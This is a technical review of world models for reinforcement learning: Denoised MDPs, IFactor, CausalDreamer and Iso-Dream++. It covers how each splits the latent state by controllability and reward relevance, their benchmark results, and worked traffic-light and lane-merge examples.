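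Adding camera jitter cut the model's return to less than half of what it was with video alone. Decoded images showed that the model had separated the robot from the moving camera, so a clean split was evidently not enough for a good policy here. CURL did clearly better, and Wang and colleagues suggest that its random crops happen to suit shifted images.

With SAC as the policy algorithm, the Denoised MDP's returns were lower, at 587, 310, 288 and 187 for the four variants. It still outperformed both other world models in three of them, but TIA scored slightly higher with the plain video background, at 318. The size of the Denoised MDP's advantage therefore depends on the policy algorithm.

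Tuning may have helped as well. Wang and colleagues chose $\beta$ separately for each combination of task and variant, but they ran TIA with the weights its creators had recommended for each task before the noisy sensor and jitter variants existed. They report that several values of $\beta$ usually work well. A weaker penalty often did better in noiseless scenes, and a stronger one sometimes did better in noisy scenes.

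### A robot desk with a television

The second benchmark modifies RoboDesk, a simulated robot arm at a desk. Wang and colleagues added a television that plays ordinary colour videos behind the desk. Pressing a green button turns on a small light and tints the television picture green. The agent earns reward for moving the arm close to the button, for pressing it, and for how green the picture is.

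This scene contains all four kinds of information:

| | Affects the reward | Does not affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent can influence it** | Arm, button, light on the desk, green hue | Blocks, handle and other movable objects |
| **Agent cannot influence it** | Television content, noise in the button's sensor | Flickering lights, shaking camera |

In the decoded images, the $x$ part of the Denoised MDP tracked the arm, the button, the light and the hue, and the $y$ part tracked the television programme, the camera and the lighting. In this example, its policy earned an average return of 628, compared with 519 and 436 for those of the other two world models. Over five runs, it generally outperformed all the baselines.

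SAC failed on this task even with access to the simulator's state. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the television's strong effect on the reward. To use SAC as an upper bound, they had to give it a reward that didn't depend on what the television was showing. The failure illustrates that an uncontrollable reward term can seriously harm learning even when the agent has access to the state.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the Denoised MDP encoder had kept information about the robot. They fine-tuned several encoders to predict the arm's nine joint positions from single images, using training sets of 5,000 to 150,000 images. The Denoised MDP encoder had the lowest error across a wide range of these sizes. When every encoder could use three consecutive images, PI-SAC did better, but CURL and DBC did not. This is good evidence that the Denoised MDP encoder kept the useful part of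 the scene. It doesn't show what else the encoder kept, since an encoder that keeps the flickering lights can still predict joint positions.

*Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models*, a later paper that proposes a competing method, agrees that the Denoised MDP separates relevant from irrelevant content, but describes its performance under distraction as moderate and its variance as higher. Wang and colleagues' own results also show considerable spread. With camera jitter, the Denoised MDP's standard deviation was 114 on a mean of 254, though TIA's was larger, at 160 on a mean of 152.

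### Which uncontrollable variables the benchmarks contain

Wang and colleagues list only three items as uncontrollable and reward-relevant: the background patch that disturbs a sensor, the television content, and the noise in the button's sensor. The designers regard all three as noise, with good reason, since the cheetah should run fast however the background affects its measured speed, and the arm should press the green button whatever is on television. They grant that the sensor noise is only roughly additive, but SAC on the true state, without information about the background, scored 920 with the noisy sensor and 910 without it, so ignoring the background clearly did not hurt performance.

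The experiments therefore confirm that the method can remove uncontrollable variables that don't affect the best action. They don't include a traffic light, or another agent whose movements should change what the robot does.

Reacher Easy comes closest, because the arm can't move the ball. The reward depends on the distance between them, which is not a sum of a term for the arm and a term for the ball, so, as in the crossing example, the ball has to be in $x$. On their project page, Wang and colleagues describe the $x$ part as correctly containing only the positions of the robot and the target, though they don't list the ball as a separate item.

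The decoded images alone don't prove this. Wang and colleagues show what $x$ contains by varying $x$ and holding $y$ fixed, so an object that never moves appears in the images whether $x$ or $y$ stores it. The returns are better evidence. The policy receives only $x$ and couldn't reliably reach a randomly placed ball without information about its position, yet Wang and colleagues report good performance on every task in every variant.

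The method can keep a reward-relevant variable that the agent can't control, but the ball is an easy case. It stays still, so it adds no new information to $x$ after the first image, and it affects the reward at every step of every episode. A pedestrian is a harder case because they move unpredictably and may affect the reward only rarely.

### How the penalty could push out a traffic light

As the crossing example showed, the traffic light belongs in $x$, but training may not put it there. The following calculation is an inference from the loss, not an experimental result.

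The decoder receives both $x$ and $y$, so the image error is the same wherever the model stores the light's colour. Where the model stores it therefore depends only on the reward error and the KL terms. Suppose the light is red or green with equal probability each time the car arrives, and stays that way while the car decides. Its colour then carries 0.69 nats of information. Let $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.125$ and the variance of the reward prediction be 1, and ignore the allowance of 3 nats for now. The recordings contain all four combinations of light and action equally often, with the same rewards as before (1 for entering on green, −10 for entering on red, 0 for waiting).

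| Where the model stores the light | Information cost | Reward error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In $x$, before the car decides | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Only in $y$ | 0.09 | 3.78 | 3.87 |
| In $y$, and in $x$ only once the car has entered | 0.43 | 0 | 0.43 |

Storing the light only in $y$ forces the model to use the additive reward. That reward is off by 2.75 in every cell, so half the squared error is 3.78. With recordings this varied, the error is large enough to rule out this placement.

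The last row has the lowest penalty but leads to a poor policy. The encoder sees the image after the car has entered, so it can record in $x$ whether the light was red at that point. The reward model then fits every recorded reward exactly. The penalty for this applies only when the car enters, which is half the time, so it averages 0.35 nats, plus 0.09 for keeping the light in $y$ for the decoder. But the policy has to decide earlier, when $x$ contains nothing about the light. In the learned model, entering has a random outcome worth −4.5 on average, so the policy always waits.

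The training loop can then make the problem worse. A policy that always waits produces recordings in which the light never affects the reward. An additive model fits these recordings exactly, and the light can stay in $y$ with a penalty of 0.09. Recordings from the careful driver who never enters on red have the same effect from the start.

Several things could prevent this. With $\beta = 1$, the penalty would be 0.69 for the first placement and 1.04 for the last, so the model would put the light where it belongs. The allowance of 3 nats also helps, because if the rest of $x$ uses less than the allowance, the light adds no penalty in $x$ but adds 0.09 in $y$. Keeping a light on a regular timer also adds little penalty, because the model can predict its changes.

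The penalty depends on how hard something is to predict, not on how much it matters, so keeping an erratically moving person in $x$ incurs one of the largest penalties. Even a pedestrian who reacts to the robot, and who therefore belongs in $x$ by definition, may end up in $y$. Suppose the model's prediction error for that person is 0.5 nats per step if it takes the robot into account and 1.5 nats if it doesn't. With $\beta = 0.125$, the penalty is only 0.19 in $y$, compared with 0.5 in $x$, so training favors $y$. In general, once the allowance is used up, the penalty is smaller in $x$ only if knowing the robot's state and actions removes at least seven eighths of the prediction error. A simulated robot's own body easily meets that condition, since it moves almost exactly as commanded, but a person usually won't.

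A designer who uses this method for a robot that operates near people should therefore train with several values of $\beta$, including 1, and collect recordings in which the robot's choices differ in otherwise similar situations. If the policy responds to pedestrians at $\beta = 1$ but stops responding as $\beta$ falls, the penalty has probably removed them from $x$.

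## Keeping every reward-relevant variable in IFactor and CausalDreamer

The policy in a Denoised MDP can miss an unpredictable pedestrian because it receives only one part of the reward-relevant state. IFactor (Liu et al., 2023) sorts state variables into four categories by whether the agent controls them and whether they are relevant to reward, and its policy receives all the reward-relevant ones, including those the agent doesn't control. CausalDreamer (October 2026) adds the same four categories to a large video model after the model's main training.

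### Four blocks that can influence one another

IFactor divides the latent state $s_t$ into four blocks. In the superscripts, $a$ means directly controlled, $r$ means reward-relevant, and a bar means "not". The driving examples come from Liu and colleagues.

| Block | Example | Inputs for predicting its next value |
|---|---|---|
| $s^{ar}$ | Speed, position and direction of the agent's car | Both reward-relevant blocks and the action |
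| $s^{\bar a r}$ | Surrounding cars, weather | Both reward-relevant blocks |
| $s^{a \bar r}$ | Music, ornaments in the car | All four blocks and the action |
| $s^{\bar a \bar r}$ | Remote scenery | All four blocks |

Suppose the agent steers left to cut in ahead of another car. One step later, the agent's position, which is part of $s^{ar}$, has changed. The other driver reacts to that position by braking, so a step after that, the other car's speed, which is part of $s^{\bar a r}$, has changed. That speed then determines how much room the agent has. Denoised MDPs can represent this exchange only by putting both cars into $x$. IFactor can keep them in separate blocks because each block's prediction uses the previous values of the other. IFactor assumes only that the blocks don't affect one another within a single step.

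The two reward-relevant blocks never depend on the two reward-irrelevant ones. If the music affected how the car moved, for example, it would be reward-relevant by definition. IFactor can therefore imagine futures using only the reward-relevant blocks. The actor and critic work as in Dreamer and receive only $s^r_t = (s^{ar}_t, s^{\bar a r}_t)$.

The reward predictor also receives both blocks and can combine them in any way, so IFactor doesn't need the reward to be additive. In the traffic light example, it can exactly represent a reward of 1 for entering on green and −10 for entering on red.

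### Tying the blocks to reward and action

The basic training objective resembles Dreamer's, with a separate weight on the KL term of each block:

$$\ln p(o_t \mid s_t) + \ln p(r_t \mid s^r_t) - \sum_{k=1}^{4} \beta_k\, \mathrm{KL}_k$$

Liu and colleagues add terms that reward the correct placement of information. Let $R_t$ be the return from step $t$ onwards, and let $c_t$ stand for the last two actions and the previous reward-relevant state, $(a_{t-1}, a_t, s^r_{t-1})$. Let $s^a_t$ contain both directly controlled blocks, and $s^{\bar a}_t$ and $s^{\bar r}_t$ the two blocks outside each category. Training then also maximises

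$$\lambda_1\big[I(R_t; s^r_t, c_t) - I(R_t; s^{\bar r}_t, c_t)\big] + \lambda_2\big[I(a_{t-1}; s^a_t, s_{t-1}) - I(a_{t-1}; s^{\bar a}_t, s_{t-1})\big]$$

The first bracket is large if the reward-relevant blocks help to predict the return and the other blocks don't. The second works the same way for the latest action. Because $c_t$ appears on both sides of the first bracket, the term penalises the reward-irrelevant blocks only for information about the return that $c_t$ doesn't already contain. TIA's adversarial loss lacks this condition, so if strictly applied, it pushes the bird by the window out of the distractor model. In IFactor, $c_t$ already includes the action of opening the curtain, so the bird's departure adds no information about the return and the bird can stay among the reward-irrelevant variables.

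Mutual information is hard to compute for images and neural networks, so Liu and colleagues estimate each of the four quantities with an extra network $T$, using the identity

$$I(X;Y) = \sup_T\; \mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}[T(x,y)] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(y)}\big[e^{T(x,y)}\big]$$

The network learns to give high scores to pairs that occurred together and low scores to pairs matched at random. The better it tells them apart, the higher the estimate. Training alternates between improving these networks and updating the world model while they are held fixed. For the two subtracted quantities, the world model learns to lower an estimate that a network has learned to raise, so IFactor uses a form of the adversarial training that Denoised MDPs avoid.

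Defining a variable as reward-relevant doesn't guarantee that training will put it in the right block. In noisy tasks, Liu and colleagues weight the KL terms of the reward-relevant blocks four or eight times as heavily as those of the other blocks. With weights of 2 and 0.25, the earlier traffic-light calculation gives much the same result for IFactor. Storing the light in a reward-relevant block as soon as it comes into view incurs a penalty of $2 \times 0.69 = 1.39$. Storing it in a reward-irrelevant block, and copying it over only once the car has entered, incurs an average penalty of 0.87 and fits the recorded rewards equally well. But then the policy's input doesn't include the light when it has to choose an action.

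The $\lambda_1$ term favours the correct placement because the light helps predict the return before the car enters. With $\lambda_1 = 0.1$, the value Liu and colleagues use, this advantage is only about 0.07. Equal KL weights would remove the problem. Liu and colleagues recommend them for recovering the true variables, but recommend unequal weights for making policy training more stable by suppressing noise.

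### What the identifiability theorem promises

Liu and colleagues prove that the four blocks are *block-wise identifiable*, meaning each learned block corresponds one to one with a true block. The model might store the sum and difference of two cars' positions instead of the positions themselves, but it wouldn't mix them with the scenery.

The proof starts with the directly controlled variables, whose distribution changes with the action while that of the others stays the same. It then separates the reward-relevant variables, since only they influence the return. The overlap of these two groups is $s^{ar}$, and the other three blocks follow by elimination. In plain words, the argument assumes that:

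- the environment has the four-block structure, with no effects within a single step;
- the current image and the return together determine the whole latent state and any remaining influences on the return, through a smooth mapping with a smooth inverse;
- the way the image and return respond to small changes in the latent state varies enough from state to state, which rules out a linear mapping, for example;
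- every combination of values in the blocks $s^{ar}$, $s^{\bar a r}$ and $s^{a \bar r}$ can occur.

The last assumption appears in the proof but not in the theorem's own list.

Liu and colleagues consider the second assumption reasonable because the mapping includes all the noise that affects the observations. The assumption is still demanding, because a single image shows neither speeds nor hidden objects. A trained IFactor model has a memory that can help here, but the theorem is about what can be determined from the current image and return.

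Recordings of the careful driver violate the assumption that every combination can occur, because the car is never in the junction while the light is red. More generally, if two variables always have the same value in the recordings, such as a proxy and the feature the designers intended the agent to pursue, no method can use those recordings to tell them apart.

Even if every assumption holds, the theorem applies only to a model that reproduces the data distribution exactly. It doesn't guarantee that training will find such a model, or bound how much the blocks may be mixed when the fit is only approximate. *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) makes this limit explicit in a newer theorem of the same kind, which applies to global minimisers of a loss, the models with the lowest achievable loss. The newer theorem also requires the actions to vary when the state is the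 same, which again excludes the careful driver, who always waits on red.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that this limit matters in practice. The mutual-information terms aren't part of the theorem, so a perfect fit would separate the blocks without them. But when the researchers removed these terms, the blocks became entangled in RoboDesk and in the Reacher task with a shaking camera, and the policy's return in the Reacher task dropped markedly. Recovery was nearly perfect on synthetic data they had generated to satisfy the theorem.

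### Returns on noisy control tasks

Liu and colleagues tested IFactor on the control tasks that Wang and colleagues had built for Denoised MDPs, in the same noiseless version and three noisy ones. These are average returns after a million environment steps:

| Variant | Cheetah Run, IFactor | Cheetah Run, Denoised MDP | Walker Walk, IFactor | Walker Walk, Denoised MDP | Reacher Easy, IFactor | Reacher Easy, Denoised MDP |
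|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseless | 874 | 771 | 966 | 947 | 924 | 686 |
| Video background | 573 | 431 | 917 | 790 | 963 | 544 |
| Video and noisy sensor | 456 | 400 | 701 | 661 | 839 | 561 |
| Video and camera jitter | 418 | 294 | 524 | 291 | 736 | 213 |

IFactor's average was the highest or tied for highest in all twelve settings, including against TIA, Dreamer and CURL. Some of the differences are small compared with the spread between runs. For instance, with the noisy sensor, the standard deviations on Walker Walk were 174 for IFactor and 120 for the Denoised MDP. Liu and colleagues ran IFactor three times per setting and took most of the other scores from Wang and colleagues' paper.

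The mutual-information terms explain little of this lead. Liu and colleagues set the weights of these terms to zero in eleven of the twelve settings, where they found the block structure and the KL terms sufficient. A split isn't always necessary for a high score, either. DreamerPro, a version of Dreamer that drops image reconstruction and doesn't split the state, scored 909 on Walker Walk with a video background, compared with IFactor's 917. On Reacher Easy with camera jitter, it scored 675, compared with the Denoised MDP's 213.

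IFactor's lead over the Denoised MDP was largest on Reacher Easy. On this task, a Denoised MDP has to put both the arm and the ball into $x$, while IFactor can divide them between its reward-relevant blocks. This difference may explain the lead, particularly since IFactor was also well ahead without any noise. However, no experiment isolates its effect, and the models differ in other ways.

On the noisy RoboDesk, IFactor performed about as well as the Denoised MDP over five runs and better than the other methods. Its policy input was larger, with 200 dimensions in the two reward-relevant blocks compared with 140 in the Denoised MDP's $x$. IFactor's training was less stable without the mutual-information terms.

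This parity is expected from the theorem about additive rewards, because information about what is on television can do little to improve a policy.

### Policies retrained on different blocks

Liu and colleagues also used RoboDesk to test whether the policy needs both reward-relevant blocks. They used soft actor-critic to train new policies on the output of IFactor's learned encoder. The policy that received both blocks, together called $s^r$, earned the highest return. A policy that received only the directly controlled block $s^{ar}$ did worse, as did policies that received reward-irrelevant blocks in addition to $s^r$. Liu and colleagues conclude that $s^r$ is sufficient and minimal.

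The result doesn't show that a policy needs autonomous variables. Liu and colleagues list only two items in RoboDesk as reward-relevant but uncontrollable from the start, the television content and the noise in the button's sensor. Neither should change what the arm does. If $s^{\bar a r}$ contained only these, leaving it out might make the critic's estimates noisier, but it wouldn't remove anything the best policy depends on.

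A more likely explanation is that $s^{\bar a r}$ also contains part of the robot. Like the angle of the pole, some of the robot's position counts as uncontrollable under IFactor's one-step definition. Liu and colleagues note that this position follows from the previous position and velocity rather than from the latest action. In their list for the DeepMind tasks, the agent appears in both reward-relevant categories. The only other uncontrollable, reward-relevant item is the background that disturbs the noisy sensor. When they trained new decoders on individual blocks in these tasks, $s^{ar}$ alone reproduced the robot's movement only partially, while $s^{ar}$ and $s^{\bar a r}$ together reproduced it precisely.

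The comparison therefore shows that a policy needs information about the parts of the agent's body that respond with a delay. Wang and colleagues would agree, because their definition puts those parts into $x$, so the comparison doesn't settle the dispute about traffic lights and weather. The ball in Reacher Easy is better evidence that IFactor keeps an uncontrollable variable when the best action depends on it, although Liu and colleagues' list omits the ball. The policy needed the ball's position to score 963, but it would also need this in a Denoised MDP.

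A more informative experiment would use a task in which an autonomous variable changes the best action, such as a crossing with a traffic light. The researchers would put the agent's whole body in one block and the light in another, then train policies with and without the light's block. They would repeat this in a version where the light only adds a bonus. Under the additive theorem, removing the light's block would hurt the policy in the first version but not in the second.

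### Adding the four groups to a pretrained video model

IFactor trains its encoder, dynamics and blocks together from the start, which would take a lot of compute to repeat for a large video model. *CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) adds the four categories after the main training. It starts from a Dreamer 4-style model with 350 million parameters, described in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026). Hansen and Wang trained that model on 200 simulated control tasks with recorded actions and rewards.

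This model's *tokenizer* compresses each video frame into 64 vectors of 64 numbers, and its transformer predicts the next frame's vectors from earlier ones and the actions. The tokenizer was trained only to reconstruct images, so its output $V_t$ doesn't separate the robot from the wallpaper. Jha and colleagues freeze the tokenizer and train four small networks that each take all of $V_t$ and produce one quarter of a new code $z_t$. The networks for the two controllable groups also receive the latest action.

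The four groups have to serve two purposes. Together they must allow a decoder $Q$ to recover $V_t$, and the two reward-relevant groups must allow a network $h$ to predict the reward:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert Q(z_t) - V_t \rVert^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{CE}\big(h(z^{ar}_t, z^{\bar a r}_t),\, r_t\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy between the predicted distribution over rewards and the recorded reward, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. At the start of training, $Q$ returns its input unchanged, which encourages $z_t$ to stay close to $V_t$. $z_t$ also has the same shape as $V_t$, so the pretrained transformer can work with it. Jha and colleagues then freeze the new networks and fine-tune the transformer to predict $z_t$ instead of $V_t$. The two stages took 212 GPU-hours.

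This pressure to separate information is weaker than in IFactor because CausalDreamer has no KL terms for the groups and no mutual-information terms. Every group can use the whole frame, so nothing prevents a group labelled uncontrollable from storing information about the robot's arm. The loss favours storing reward information in the reward-relevant groups but doesn't penalise storing it elsewhere.

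The reward predictor $h$ also uses the reward of a single step, whereas IFactor's mutual-information term uses the return. A traffic light affects that step's reward only when the car enters the intersection. Before then, $h$ provides no training signal for putting the light in a reward-relevant group, although the network might put it there anyway because it processes all frames in the same way.

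To choose actions, CausalDreamer samples 256 action sequences of 32 steps, predicts the total reward of each, keeps the best 32 and samples again around them, for four rounds. It carries out 16 steps and then plans again. The reward predictions come from a transformer output that uses all four groups, not from $h$. The planner can therefore still use information about a traffic light or a pedestrian that training put into the wrong group, but no distractors or proxies are filtered out of its input either.

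### Planning scores on familiar, altered and new tasks

Jha and colleagues compared CausalDreamer with the pretrained model on 20 tasks, with one episode for each of 20 random seeds. They rescaled the returns so that random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1.

| Tasks | Pretrained model | CausalDreamer |
|---|---|---|
| Ten familiar tasks, average | 0.175 | 0.199 |
| Cup Catch, new background | 0.088 | 0.175 |
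| Finger Turn, new background | 0.087 | 0.316 |
| Pushing a banana instead of a cube | 0.005 | 0.222 |
| First changed maze | 0.260 | 0.240 |
| Second changed maze | 0.388 | 0.363 |
| Third changed maze | 0.647 | 0.527 |
| All six altered tasks, average | 0.246 | 0.307 |
| Four new environments, average | 0.028 | −0.055 |

CausalDreamer did better on six of the familiar tasks and worse on four. Much of its lead came from Finger Turn, where it scored 0.237 against 0.067. Without that task, the averages would be 0.195 and 0.187. Jha and colleagues also fine-tuned the pretrained transformer for the same number of steps without the four groups. This control scored 0.167, so extra training alone probably doesn't explain the small improvement, although the score comes from only ten of the seeds. They report no such control for the altered tasks, where CausalDreamer's lead was larger.

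In the altered tasks, CausalDreamer had a clear lead when the background or the pushed object changed. When only the background changes, most of the resulting change in $z_t$ falls into the reward-irrelevant groups. But CausalDreamer did worse in all three changed mazes. Walls are uncontrollable and reward-relevant, because they determine which routes reach the goal, so the method did not help in the altered tasks that changed this kind of variable, and it may have hurt. However, the differences in two of the mazes are tiny, and even the difference in the third could be due to chance.

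The frozen tokenizer is one likely source of trouble in changed mazes. Hansen and Wang found that it can redraw an unfamiliar maze with the agent and goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from its training data. The model then plans a route through the wrong maze. Reconstruction quality was about 17 decibels on ten tasks absent from training and 38 on familiar ones, so the squared error was roughly a hundred times as large on the new tasks. Both models in Jha and colleagues' comparison use this tokenizer, so it can explain why unfamiliar layouts are difficult but not why CausalDreamer did worse than the other model.

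More data may help more than splitting the state on unseen tasks. Hansen and Wang fine-tuned the tokenizer and the transformer on 50 recordings of human play from each task, which raised their planning score on the unseen tasks from 0.276 to 0.362. Neither model that Jha and colleagues tested did meaningfully better than random actions in the four new environments, though their scores are on a different scale from Hansen and Wang's.

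Jha and colleagues acknowledge that the transformer doesn't enforce the split. It can use the action to predict every group, including the uncontrollable ones, and its reward output can use the reward-irrelevant groups. They didn't test whether the controllable groups capture the effects of actions, or whether the reward-relevant groups contain everything relevant to the reward. They report no significance tests.

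A suggested next step is an attention mask that would limit the action and the reward output to the appropriate groups. The split would then have a real influence on planning, but mistakes in it would be more serious. If training had put information about a pedestrian into a reward-irrelevant group, the mask would keep the reward output from using it, and the planner could no longer take the pedestrian into account. A designer should therefore check which groups hold such variables before adding the mask.

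## Planning around people and other agents with Iso-Dream

IFactor gives the policy the current state of the surrounding cars, but a driver also has to anticipate where those cars will be a few seconds later. *Iso-Dream* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) introduced an agent that predicts the uncontrollable part of the scene several steps ahead and uses those predictions to choose its action. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations* (Pan, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extended it to Iso-Dream++, in which other cars can react to the agent. Modelling these reactions helps the agent drive, but also lets it learn to exploit them.

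### Three branches and an inverse loss

Iso-Dream starts from Dreamer and gives it two latent states, each with its own memory and predictor:

$$s_{t+1} \sim p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t), \qquad z_{t+1} \sim p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t)$$

The *action-conditioned branch* predicts $s$ using the agent's action, while the *action-free branch* predicts $z$ without it. A third branch encodes the still background from the first few images and makes no predictions. As in CF-JEPA, an inverse loss ties $s$ to the agent's actions.

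As in TIA, each branch produces its own picture, and masks blend the pictures into one image. The model decodes the controllable picture from the $s_t$ it predicted before the current frame arrived, but the uncontrollable picture from a $z_t$ that the encoder computed using that frame. Anything that doesn't follow from the past and the action is therefore easier to reconstruct from $z_t$. Pan and colleagues chose this arrangement to prevent *training collapse*, in which the action-conditioned branch captures nearly everything that moves and the action-free branch learns almost nothing.

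Even with this arrangement, the split still varied from run to run. Iso-Dream++ therefore trains both branches with actions the agent did not take. From the same state, the action-conditioned branch predicts the next $s$ for the recorded action and for its opposite, and training increases the variance between the two predictions. The action-free branch also receives actions for this purpose, and training reduces the variance of its predictions. Its action input is always zero when the policy learns or acts. In ten-seed comparisons, these constraints raised returns on most of the control tasks, especially on Finger Spin, where Pan and colleagues had seen severe collapse.

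In both versions, the designer rather than the model decides whether the uncontrollable part matters to the task, by giving the reward predictor and the policy either $s$ alone or both $s$ and $z$. The choice applies to all of $z$, so a designer who keeps the other cars also keeps any moving clouds.

### Looking ahead without searching over actions

For tasks such as driving, the action-free branch predicts $z$ for the next $\tau$ steps before the agent acts. Let the rows of the matrix $Z_t$ be the present $z_t$ and these predictions. An attention mechanism combines them with the present controllable state:

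$$e_t = \mathrm{softmax}(s_t Z_t^\top)\, Z_t + s_t$$

The product $s_t Z_t^\top$ gives one score for each moment, and the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add to 1. With two moments scored 2 and 0, for example, the weights would be 0.88 and 0.12. Iso-Dream adds the weighted average of the $z$ values to $s_t$ and passes the result, $e_t$, to the actor and critic. Training can therefore increase the weight on the moment when another car will be closest.

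CausalDreamer has to sample hundreds of action sequences because each one may lead to a different future. In Iso-Dream, the agent's actions don't affect the predicted $z$, so the model can use the same forecast of $z$ for every action. During policy training, the model first predicts $z$ for the whole imagined period. It then alternates between sampling an action from $e_t$ and predicting the next $s$.

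The model computes the forecasts from $z_t$ and the branch's memory, so they contain no information beyond these. In principle, a policy that received both could learn to forecast the traffic, but it doesn't need to if it is given the forecasts.

### Results on a simulated highway

Pan and colleagues tested the agent in CARLA, a driving simulator. The agent sees 64 by 64 images from a camera on its roof and has 1,000 time steps to drive as far as possible along a highway with 30 other vehicles. The reward at each step is

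$$r_t = v_t \cdot u\, \Delta t - 10^{-4} I_t - |\text{steer}_t|$$

where $v_t$ is the car's velocity, $u$ the direction of the highway, $\Delta t$ 0.05 seconds and $I_t$ the impulse of any collision. Each metre of progress is thus worth 1 point.

After 500,000 steps, Iso-Dream++ reached an average return of about 60, compared with about 25 for a Denoised MDP and 10 for DreamerV2. Iso-Dream++ did markedly worse when its policy had no forecast of the traffic ($\tau = 0$) than when it had a forecast window of 5, 10 or 15 steps. Those three windows performed similarly, with 5 steps slightly ahead, perhaps because errors accumulate in longer forecasts. The original Iso-Dream also did clearly worse when its policy received only the present $z_t$.

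These ablations, which Pan and colleagues show as learning curves, are evidence that the look-ahead helps. They don't measure the value of seeing the other cars, since the weakened agents still received the present $z_t$. The comparison with the Denoised MDP comes closer to measuring that. Pan and colleagues attribute Iso-Dream++'s lead to its forecasts, but it could also be that the Denoised MDP's information penalty removed the other cars from the policy's input. No experiment separates the two explanations.

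The camera moves with the agent, so every action shifts the whole image, but the two branches still captured different parts of the scene. When decoded, the action-conditioned branch mostly showed the mountains and trees, whose apparent motion follows from the agent's own, and the action-free branch mostly showed the other vehicles. Reusing an action-free branch trained in daylight also greatly sped up learning at night, when traffic looks different but moves in the same way. Transferring DreamerV2's undivided model helped much less.

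In a second set of experiments, videos played behind simulated robots. The designers knew that the background was irrelevant, so the policy used only $s$. These are the average returns after at most 500,000 steps:

| Task | DreamerV2 | DreamerPro | Denoised MDP | Iso-Dream | Iso-Dream++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger Spin | 755 | 721 | 635 | 800 | 938 |
| Hopper Stand | 260 | 295 | 104 | 746 | 877 |
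| Walker Walk | 655 | 813 | 214 | 911 | 932 |
| Cheetah Run | 475 | 297 | 233 | 659 | 639 |

The Denoised MDP's score of 214 on Walker Walk is far below its score of 790 in Liu and colleagues' comparison, which allowed twice as many steps and used different videos. The large gaps between methods may therefore depend on the set-up. When Pan and colleagues tested the trained agents on more complex videos, Iso-Dream++ scored 642 on Walker Walk and DreamerPro scored 533.

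Pan and colleagues also tested the world model without a policy, on recordings of real robot arms with bouncing balls added. The balls move independently of the robot's actions, so they suit the action-free branch. Predictions 28 frames ahead reached a signal-to-noise ratio of 19.51 decibels, compared with 18.91 for the best competing model, or roughly 13 percent less squared error.

### A lane merge

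Other drivers are a harder case than bouncing balls. Suppose the agent is behind a slow truck and could move into the left lane, where a car is 12 metres behind the agent and travelling 4 metres per second faster. If the car keeps that speed, it hits the agent after 3 seconds. If its driver brakes at 2 metres per second squared as soon as the agent moves over, their speeds match after 2 seconds. By then the car has gained 4 metres, which leaves a gap of 8 metres.

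Let a successful merge earn 5 and a crash −100. Waiting until the car has passed and then merging earns 3. If the driver brakes with probability $p$, merging at once is the better choice only when

$$5p - 100(1-p) > 3$$

so $p$ has to exceed about 98 percent.

Suppose this driver always brakes for a merging car and never brakes otherwise, and that the agent merged in half of the recorded encounters. The action-free branch gets no information about the agent's choice, so before either car has moved, its best forecast is a 50 percent chance of braking, whatever the agent does. Under this forecast, merging is worth $0.5 \times 5 - 0.5 \times 100 = -47.5$, so the policy waits, even though the true value of merging is 5. If the agent had merged in 99 of 100 recorded encounters, the branch would predict braking almost every time, and an agent that stayed in its lane would wrongly expect a gap to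 open.

A driver who reacts is neither autonomous nor directly controlled, and so doesn't fit either half of a two-way split.

An action-conditioned branch can learn that other drivers brake when the agent merges, but the reliability of its forecast depends on how the recordings were made. Suppose that only half of all drivers brake, and that the people who made the recordings merged only after the other driver had flashed the headlights, a signal too faint for the camera. Every recorded merge then ends with braking, so the model predicts a reward of 5 for merging. An agent that merged without waiting for the signal would average −47.5.

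*The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) distinguishes two probabilities that this model does not separate, $P(Y \mid h, a)$ and $P(Y \mid h, \mathrm{do}(a))$, where $Y$ is the person's response, $h$ the history so far and $a$ the action. The first is the probability of the response when someone chose the action for their own reasons. A planner needs the second, which is the probability of the response when the system sets the action. Recordings can supply it only if they contain enough examples of the action and $h$ includes everything that influenced both the choice and the response, such as the flash of the headlights.

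### How Iso-Dream++ lets other cars react

Iso-Dream++ keeps the two branches and adds a link from the agent's state to the rest of the traffic:

$$z_{t+1} \sim p(z_{t+1} \mid z_t, w_t s_t)$$

A small network takes $s_t$ and $z_t$ as input and sets the gate $w_t$ to 0 or 1. The gate can stay closed most of the time, while the traffic evolves by itself. It should open when the agent moves into another car's lane or, in a table hockey game, hits the puck. Byrd and colleagues acknowledged that CF-JEPA would need roughly this kind of extension to handle people working beside the robot.

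Each look-ahead uses the link only for its first step, because the agent's later positions depend on actions it hasn't chosen yet. In the merge, the forecast shows no braking while the agent is still in its own lane. But the procedure repeats at every imagined step, so after an imagined merge, the next forecast includes the driver's reaction, and the predicted reward reflects that no crash follows. The policy can therefore learn that merging is worthwhile, even though no single forecast covers the whole manoeuvre.

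In Pan and colleagues' example drives, the agent without the link tended to stay behind the vehicle ahead in heavy traffic, while the agent with the link overtook. They explain that the first agent could not predict that other cars would slow down for it. Their explanation matches the calculation for the action-free branch. The numerical evidence is less specific because the comparison of returns removes the link and the variance constraints together. Pan and colleagues consider the link the more important of the two in CARLA.

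The reward in these experiments penalizes collisions but no other effect on other drivers, so the agent isn't penalized for forcing someone to brake hard. Some of the gain from overtaking may therefore come from making other cars brake, and the return doesn't show how much. The collision penalty is also small. If the simulator measures impulse in newton-seconds, a 1,500-kilogram car that hits something at 10 metres per second and stops loses 1.5 points, the same as the reward for 1.5 metres of progress, although a crash presumably also prevents further progress.

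Planning around other people's reactions predates these world models. According to *Human-Oriented World Model* (2026), Sadigh and colleagues included a human driver's responses in the dynamics of an autonomous car's planner in 2016. A car's influence on another driver can also last longer than one manoeuvre. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) models a driver who slows down when a car merges in front but may shift from defensive to aggressive driving over repeated encounters. A planner that predicts only the immediate reaction would overestimate the value of repeatedly merging in front of that driver.

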